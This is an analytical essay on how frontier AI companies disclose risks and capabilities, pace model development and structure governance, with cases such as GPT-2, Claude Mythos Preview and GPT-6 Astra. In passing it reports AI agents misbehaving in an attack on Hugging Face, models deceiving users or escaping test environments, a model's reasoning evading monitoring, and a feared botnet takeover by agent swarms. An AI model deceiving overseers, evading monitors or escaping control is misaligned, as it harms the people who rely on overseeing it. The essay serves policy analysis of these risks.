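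OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Amodei's decision, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most. Perrigo thought the decision had probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told him it was probably the right decision but "not totally clear-cut". By Karnofsky's test this was a real sacrifice, although the company also benefited, because many people in AI safety took the decision as proof that Anthropic put safety before money. It is now good publicity too, since Amodei has told the story to a magazine, a policy institute and a podcast.

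### The danger of saying nothing

A company that followed Karnofsky's default too strictly could build a dangerous model and tell nobody. Governments would then prepare for the models they could see while the company held a much stronger one. A model can harm outsiders before its release, as in the Hugging Face attack. Progress inside a company can also speed up without any visible sign. According to NPR, METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI tools were helping its researchers, which nobody could have worked out from a list of product launches.

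Silence about its progress also makes it harder for a company to warn of danger later. Amodei told Perrigo that if making AI safe proved nearly impossible, he would want "very strong evidence" to take to officials. A company that had hidden its progress for years would first have to convince those officials that its models were powerful.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by treating evidence of risk, evidence of capability and technical methods differently. Evidence of risk includes tests in which a model deceives its users, breaks out of its test environment or helps with a weapon. Outsiders need this evidence early, with enough detail to check it. They also need evidence of capability, such as benchmark scores, to see what is coming, but a plain table is enough. Publishing methods for training better or cheaper models mostly helps rivals, and a company can keep those methods private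 without hiding any danger.

Some work is hard to classify as either safety research or product development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This makes a chatbot better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people in AI safety often debated whether this training was really safety research, and argued that it was. Similarly, a successful hack by a model shows that the model is both dangerous and impressive. The company has to decide how much it can say about the danger without advertising the model or explaining how to copy the hack.

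### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said it would not release the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It published a much smaller version, some sample texts and a technical paper. In May 2019 it released a somewhat larger version and shared the two largest with partners who were studying how society could prepare for such models. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions then available. It later released the full model.

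OpenAI was candid about GPT-2's limits. It said it had chosen the published samples by hand, that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI was less careful about the method. It withheld GPT-2's weights, data and training code, but explained that the model was a direct scale-up of an earlier one, with more than ten times as many weights and more than ten times the data. A well-equipped laboratory could work from that. By its six-month review, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. It had expected some replication and hoped only to gain time for discussion. Refusing to release a model can also attract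 as much attention as a flashy demonstration. The GPT-2 announcement brought OpenAI wide public attention, and some researchers dismissed it as a stunt, as The Decoder recalled.

### Claude Mythos Preview as warning and advertisement

Anthropic faced the same problem on 7 April 2026, with much stronger evidence of danger. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It promised up to $100m in free use and donated $4m to open-source security groups.

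The post described three flaws that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of its description, which is a short code computed from the text that does not reveal it. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had written it by April. This lets outsiders eventually verify part of the claim without helping attackers exploit flaws that are still unfixed.

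In response to the warning, German banks consulted the authorities and the Bank of England reported more testing of AI risks, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, while no model before April 2025 could do them at all. But the systems it attacked had almost no defences. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

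The same post was also good advertising, with coding scores higher than any earlier model's, a list of famous partners and the price they would pay once the free use ran out. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and filed preliminary paperwork within about two months. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else" and that many of his colleagues saw the model as more of the same. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting disaster.

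A month later, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, Techzine reported, and people could not check and fix them fast enough. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that almost none had been fixed and that Anthropic expected the public to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. The British results don't show whether he is right, because the comparison in Scientific American was with models at least a year older than Mythos.

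Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for withholding the details of unfixed flaws. Its update explained that, by convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it private for 90 days or until about 45 days after a fix, whichever comes first. But this does not justify withholding the number of flaws confirmed, reported and fixed. Those totals would not help an attacker, and an independent expert can check a sample of the flaws in confidence.

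On 9 June, nine weeks after the warning, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards against dangerous uses. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus wrote that the company had played the media "like a fiddle" and compared the episode to GPT-2. That is too harsh, because Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to sell such models with safeguards, and the original Mythos remained restricted. Still, restricting this class of model temporarily cost Anthropic less than restricting it permanently would have. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic had delayed when it believed it was ahead of its rivals. The April announcement both helped defenders and promoted the company, and outsiders can't tell from the post which purpose mattered more to Anthropic.

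### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two organisations published its results on the same test, ARC-AGI-3, but gave very different impressions. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers.

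ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra did better with these features, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

ARC Prize, which created the test, put both scores in the first line of its summary. It warned that the games are much simpler than the real world and said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a human. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave only the 99.9% score in its opening. Its results table put that score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote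 that Astra had used OpenAI's harness.

The technology site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra leads Sol by 92.1 points in OpenAI's table. When both models use the same harness, the lead is 54.9 points, which is still very large, so the change of harness accounts for about 40% of the apparent gain. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the misleading comparison.

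OpenAI had a serious argument for its harness. Its July 2026 post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, explained that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long history. OpenAI's products do neither, so the higher score is a better guide to what customers get. People assessing danger also want to know the most a model can do. But the post shows that OpenAI knew how much the settings mattered, because they had raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public set of games. Five weeks later, OpenAI compared Astra with those settings against Sol without them.

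The launch post also presented a dangerous capability as an achievement. Its opening listed a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, alongside the mathematics results. The post called Astra the world's most "aligned" model, but reported only much further down that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for including this result, but a reader who stopped after the opening would have missed it.

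### A checklist for one announcement

Before publishing, someone with the authority to delay the announcement can go through the draft with this list.

1. Compare models under the same conditions, and put scores obtained under other conditions in a separate column. If the difference appears only in a footnote, reporters will probably miss it. Figures that change after launch without an explanation are another bad sign. Fortune found five such changes in the Astra post, according to TNW, including an error rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back.
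2. State the limits next to the claim, including how often the model fails and who chose the examples, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If outsiders are the first to mention an important limit, the company has probably left it out.
3. Credit outsiders where readers will see it. OpenAI announced that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the limit from 246 to 240, but her name appeared only in a footnote. A public dispute over who made a discovery suggests that the company did not ask the earlier researchers to check its account.
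4. Give risk findings the same prominence as achievements. The company is failing at this if the opening contains only good news, or if it presents a dangerous ability as a selling point.
5. Leave out anything that works as a recipe, including training methods and details of unfixed flaws. If rivals soon reproduce the result, the announcement may have told them too much, though they may have been close already.

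A company that warns about a model and later releases a similar one should explain publicly what has changed and publish test results for the new safeguards. If it doesn't, people have good reason to treat its next warning as advertising.

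## Slowing the development of more capable models

A company can announce less, and even sell less, while its models improve as fast as before. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in late November 2026, people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said both companies held unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale. The site is partisan and its account is second-hand, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was also internal.

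Slowing development means that more capable models are built later, whether or not anyone outside the company can use them. People in the debate call this pacing, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as controlling when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability. Training continues, but at a lower rate. Withholding a product, by contrast, keeps it from people who would misuse it and from rivals who would learn from its answers, but does little to slow the company's own research. It may even speed up that research for a while, because chips that would have served customers are free for experiments.

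### What a company can slow

Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of building a model, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. A company decides how large its pretraining runs are, how often it starts them, how much research it hands to its own models, and how much it tells others about its methods.

| What the company limits | What slows down | What can still advance |
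|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | The gain from one model to the next | Cheaper training methods, and further training of existing models |
| Frequency of training runs | The arrival of each new generation | Small experiments, and a larger run later |
| Use of its newest models in research | The help each generation gives in building the next | Research by people and older models |
| Sharing of methods | Rivals that copy | The company's own models |
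| Public release | Misuse, revenue and copying | Everything inside the company |

A company that limits only one of these may gain little time. If it trains smaller models but lets its newest model search for better methods, it may soon reach the same capability with less computing power.

The use of AI in AI research matters more each year. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code shipped is a poor measure of research progress, but METR also estimates that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI help as they would without it.

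### How much time one company can buy

Suppose one company is four months ahead of its only rival, and both improve at the same pace. If the leader then halves its pace, the rival catches up after eight months, having made eight months' progress to the leader's four. At full speed, the leader would have reached that level after four months, so slowing down has delayed the frontier by four months, the size of its lead.

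The frontier is delayed by the same total amount whether the leading company slows down a little or a lot. If a company with a four-month lead cuts its pace by 10%, its rival needs 40 months to catch up. If the company stops completely, the rival needs four. Either way, the frontier ends up four months late, and the rival sets the pace from then on. In general, a company with a lead of L months that slows to a fraction p of its old pace keeps the lead for L / (1 − p) months and delays the frontier by L months.

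If several leading companies slow down together, they can delay the frontier only by as much as their lead over the nearest company outside the agreement. Suppose all the American companies halve their pace while the best Chinese developer, nine months behind, maintains its own. It would catch up after eighteen months, and the frontier would have been delayed by nine months. If every developer near the frontier joins, the delay keeps growing for as long as the agreement holds, so two years at half pace delays the frontier by one year.

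According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He hopes for "an extra year or two" for alignment work. By his estimates, an agreement among American companies alone would probably provide less time than that unless the lead over China grew. Anthropic had already said in June 2026 that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, called such an agreement an extremely complex form of arms control.

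A slowdown by the leading company has more effect when rivals copy its work, because it leaves them less to copy. Rivals read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train their models on its models' answers (distillation). If having less to copy slows a rival to three-quarters of its old pace, the rival takes sixteen months to catch up, and by then the frontier is eight months late instead of four. But researchers and investors who want faster progress may move to the rival, which would push its pace back up.

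Recursive self-improvement can shorten or lengthen a company's lead. If AI help doubles everyone's pace while the gap in capability stays the same, a four-month lead shrinks to two months. If only the leader has a model good enough to speed up research, the gap widens, and the leader can slow down a great deal before anyone catches up. Slowing down would be most valuable in that case, but it would also mean giving up the largest commercial advantage.

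### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Of these employees, 867 signed by name and 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

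Company leaders also signed the letter, including Amodei, his cofounders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the text, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

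The letter's signatories wanted tools for slowing down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Such tools might include ways to check how a rival or another country uses its chips. Because the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, supporting the letter required very little of a company.

The signatories also acknowledged that no company can realistically slow down alone, which Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. In that situation, each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that nobody raced. An enforceable agreement solves the problem if every company would prefer that nobody raced, but Karnofsky doubted in 2025 that they all would. A company that would rather race won't sign, so only a law could bind it.

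### Amodei's reasons for pacing

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models. They would keep training, but take adequate time to align and safeguard models and let outsiders confirm this. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown a kind of misalignment that would be far more dangerous in a stronger system. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation for this forecast.

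Amodei still thinks the best-known earlier call for a slowdown was premature. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. Amodei says it was unclear what anyone would have done with the time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models give researchers plenty to learn from.

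That is a good argument about alignment experiments, but much protective work does not require a capable model. Companies could have used a pause in 2023 to secure their model weights better, and RAND thought the highest level of security would take years to reach. Governments could have used the pause to write standards. Karnofsky wanted more time that year for this sort of work.

Amodei proposed three steps:

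1. Each company admits embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wanted companies to work on voluntary standards while legislators worked on laws, because laws take time to pass. He also wanted tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These controls would lengthen the American lead, so American companies could slow down for longer without losing it.

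### A speed limit in law

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five principles for American legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, outlines them as follows:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. They disclose serious incidents publicly.
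2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones. An agency can lengthen the wait.
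5. An agency sets capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements, and blocks models that cross a threshold without meeting them. It need not show that the danger is imminent.

The first three would slow development only when somebody found a problem and acted on it. The waiting period would apply even to a model that passed every test. The thresholds could have the largest effect, depending on where the agency set them, but Hot Air's outline gives no numbers. Amodei preferred thresholds to a cap on computing power. A cap is easier to measure, but better methods let companies build more capable models while staying under it.

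He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He rejected Sacks's view that liability is enough.

The waiting period delays progress by less than its length, because people and older models keep working. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. During a 14-day wait, researchers would do 14 days' work at the old rate instead of 16.8. The new model could make up the missing 2.8 days' work in about 2.3 days, so the wait would delay research by about 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would delay it by about 15 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore delays progress most when AI contributes most to research. It also gives people time to study a new model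 before it influences the next one, which may be worth more than the time lost.

### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait that exempted safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait over time, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

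The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security and alignment by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued, and he conceded that they would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

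Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and planned to move more than 100 others. It began training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. It also held back full internal use of one frontier model and now requires a senior official to sign a risk assessment before a more powerful training run. It paused general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

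These are the company's own statements. The later training run, the transfer of researchers and the limit on internal use are the most informative about pacing, because they affect models that no customer has seen. The release pause mainly affects misuse, and it began only after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Some critics say that Anthropic missed its schedule and relabelled the delay as restraint. Freedom Bunker reported that the company had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its October prospectus, which it said was to protect against theft. This shows that Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay, but it does not show whether the model would otherwise have been ready for training in November.

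Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It is more than a third of a four-month lead, but it is small compared with the company's recent acceleration. A company that doubles its pace but makes no progress for six weeks of the year still makes about 1.8 times as much progress that year as it would have at its old pace (2 × 46/52).

### OpenAI's proposal and the response elsewhere

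OpenAI paused frontier training in August (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026) and again in September. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that in October Altman took employees through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, but it doubted that all frontier developers could agree on one.

A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold would concern whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. According to Anews's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they also said they would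 rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

OpenAI proposed comparing models by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the geometric average is one quarter and the perplexity is 4, roughly as uncertain as choosing among four equally likely words. A company can calculate perplexity during training, long before release, which makes it useful for pacing development.

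Pachocki, who proposed the idea on 22 November, admitted that the figure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code. Diario TI, in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, also noted that the proposal sets no initial limit, names nobody to check compliance and includes no penalty. OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law.

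The other companies have committed to less. Hassabis supported the September essay, but Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases do not show how fast Google is developing models internally, but they give no sign of restraint. Musk's short reply to the essay endorsed no particular policy, as Outlook India pointed out in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and xAI had raised $20bn to speed up its work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the companies to police themselves without asking permission or forming a cartel.

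President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook, Hot Air reported. The United States and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help them build trust, but it does not limit the training of AI models.

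### Objections to pacing

Chinese developers would not be bound by an American law, and they may be closer than Amodei thinks. Hot Air points to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November and which scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. We can't tell from that gap how many months behind the model is, and a model trained partly by distillation may fall behind when it has less to copy. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows. A lead of a year would give American companies room for a fairly long slowdown, but a lead of a month would leave almost no room without Chinese participation.

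Chips and ideas may also pile up during a slowdown, so that progress jumps when it ends. Suppose a company usually doubles the size of its training runs every six months and stops for a year while still buying chips. Its next run can then be four times as large as its last, which puts the company where it would have been without the pause, but without the intermediate models that would have revealed new problems. A company can reduce this risk by buying fewer chips, using spare ones for safety research, or returning to larger runs in small steps. Thresholds would also help, because a model that passed several at once would have to meet the requirements of each.

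Slowing AI development might also harm people by postponing cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. A year's delay would forfeit one-fiftieth of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. That threshold would be lower if the catastrophe's other harms were counted. But the extra time has to be used. Besides alignment work, Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions using it to improve security around biology laboratories.

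Antitrust law makes it harder for companies to agree to slow down together. American courts can treat a deal between competitors to restrict output as an illegal cartel, and good intentions don't automatically excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. A private agreement on training schedules or launch dates could therefore be risky. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company can still slow down by itself and publish its standards. It can also ask Congress to impose a limit on all companies or to exempt a joint agreement from antitrust law.

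Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. Scientific American noted that Anthropic issued its June warning days after filing for a share sale. Hot Air published the accusation that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists would cover models trained with 10^25 arithmetic operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. Smaller developers would then face rules that Amodei describes as aimed at frontier companies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

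Bullock's complaint is stronger than the general suspicion, because that bill conflicts with what Amodei now proposes. The waiting period would hurt the company with the best new model the most and give its rivals time to catch up, so it would not obviously protect the leader. The fixed cost of audits and lawyers is a better reason to expect large companies to benefit. Amodei has promised to make legislation on his five principles a priority, so people can judge him by which bills Anthropic supports and how much it spends on them.

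People who fear catastrophe object that pacing is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says the driver should stop, and Amodei has offered to slow from 90 km/h to about 85. If AI escapes human control after six more generations, six waits of 14 days postpone the disaster by 84 days. This estimate is generous, because he assumes no progress during the waits. If each new model made research 20% faster, as in the earlier example, the six waits would gain only about two weeks.

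Häggström wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against this, while thezvi and Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have criticised his argument. A company that stops alone delays the frontier by the length of its lead, and halving its pace would cause the same delay. The case for stopping therefore depends on how others respond. If a leading company gave up its business out of fear, legislators and the public might take the danger more seriously, but nobody knows whether they would act before its rivals caught up.

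A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replied that Amodei had not explained why he believes companies can build AI safely or how he would find out if he were wrong.

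Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time, since nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. An agency might therefore officially approve risky development. Amodei's thresholds avoid part of this problem, because a model's capabilities could trigger them before anyone had proved the model dangerous. The agency would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

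### How to tell whether a company has slowed

The best evidence that a company has slowed down would be the scores of its strongest internal model, measured repeatedly on the same difficult tests. Suppose those scores rose 12 points a year before the company promised to slow down. If they rise 6 points in the following year, the company has halved its pace by that measure. If they rise 12 points while the company sells nothing new, it has only withheld products. A single test can mislead, especially when scores are near the maximum, so the comparison needs several tests and at least a year of results to smooth out the jumps between models.

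Other records would show a change sooner. A company could report when each large training run began and how much computing power it used, what share of its chips went to capabilities research, and when it first used each new model in that research. If Anthropic's January run were much larger than the one planned for November, or if the transferred researchers quietly returned to their old teams, that would suggest the delay had done little to slow development. Anthropic's 14-day wait also applies only to models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", so the company could avoid it by deciding that a new model did not qualify.

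## Choosing a legal form and deciding who appoints the board

A company that delays a training run or keeps a model off the market gives up money its shareholders could have had. In 2023 Karnofsky worried that shareholders might sue a company for not deploying a model. They can also simply vote out the directors who held it back. The company's legal form mostly affects the risk of a lawsuit, while the directors' risk of dismissal depends on who appoints and removes the board.

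### When an ordinary board may say no

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their boards wherever their offices are. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own.

Delaware courts review most business decisions under the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues has to overturn that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors stood to gain personally. Otherwise the court won't ask whether the decision was wise, so long as it had some rational purpose.

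Courts elsewhere in America take a similar view. In 1968 an Illinois court heard a shareholder's complaint that the Chicago Cubs baseball club refused to install floodlights, although other clubs were making money from night games. The club's president allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The court did not overrule him, partly because a declining neighbourhood might hurt the club in the long run.

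The hypothetical company described earlier is worth $1tn, and its new model would earn it $2bn but has a 0.1% chance of doing $10tn of damage. Even after subtracting the expected loss from its own bankruptcy, the company expects to gain $1bn from the release. Its directors could still refuse to release the model, and record as their reasons that a disaster would bankrupt the company, that customers value caution, and that nobody should trust an estimate of 0.1%. If they had read the test results and had no stake in a rival, a shareholder suit against them would almost certainly fail. Most large companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care, which leaves shareholders little to sue for.

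An AI company's directors would probably run a greater legal risk by never asking about dangerous capabilities than by asking and then delaying a launch. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim over the 737 MAX crashes, and their insurers paid $237.5m in 2021 to settle it.

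So Karnofsky's fear was largely misplaced about a single decision to withhold a model, but the protection has limits. Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, charged for very few of its listings. Its two controlling shareholders, the founder Craig Newmark and the chief executive Jim Buckmaster, adopted a takeover defence to preserve this culture after their deaths. eBay, which owned 28%, sued, and in 2010 a Delaware court struck the defence down. The court held that because Newmark and Buckmaster had chosen a for-profit corporation, they could not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. The board of an ordinary company therefore has a reason to present every sacrifice of profit as good business, even when its real motive is to protect the public.

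The other limit applies when the company is for sale. Since the *Revlon* case of 1986, Delaware directors who decide to sell control for cash have had to seek the best price reasonably available. Suppose one buyer offers $100bn for a struggling AI company and promises to keep its safeguards, while another offers $110bn and plans to scrap them. The directors may refuse to sell, but if they sell, they generally have to take the $110bn, and the less careful buyer gets the weights, the chips and many of the staff.

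### What a public benefit corporation adds

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, or PBC, must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. They can openly say that they are sacrificing shareholder value for the other two, which Newmark and Buckmaster could not do. Lawyers generally think that a PBC's board could accept the $100bn offer, but the courts have yet to confirm this.

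Neither the statute nor any court has set weights for this balance, as the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). Directors may weigh the three equally, or give profit 20% and the others 40% each. By the same reasoning, they may give profit 90%. A decision stands if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and reached a result that at least one person of sound judgment would approve. Either releasing or withholding the invented company's model would pass that test.

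The people a PBC's public benefit is supposed to protect can't sue over it. Only shareholders can, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2m worth if that is less. Anthropic, a PBC, was worth more than $1tn when it listed in late 2026, so listing lowered the threshold from over $20bn of stock to $2m. Most people with $2m of stock are more likely to complain of too much caution, but someone who thinks Anthropic is reckless could now buy that much and sue. They would still have to show that nobody of sound judgment could have approved what the directors did.

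Anthropic itself considers PBC status insufficient. It wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the status lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them any incentive to serve it. A company can also drop the status. Musk set up xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, and the company gave up that status in May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission.

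A company loses little by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the change helps most if somebody later tries to buy the company. But a board elected by investors who want the fastest possible growth will probably pursue growth whether or not the company is a PBC.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors, so investors could put in billions of dollars without gaining a vote on who ran the company.

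On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Fried and Reiter believe that concern about safety was at least part of the reason, though they admit the directors may simply have disliked him. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision a few minutes before the public did. Other investors campaigned for his return, and OpenAI's senior managers began negotiating with the board to reinstate him.

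Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them answered that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". That answer was legally defensible because the nonprofit's directors owed their first duty to its mission, but it was likely to alarm people whose jobs and shares were at stake.

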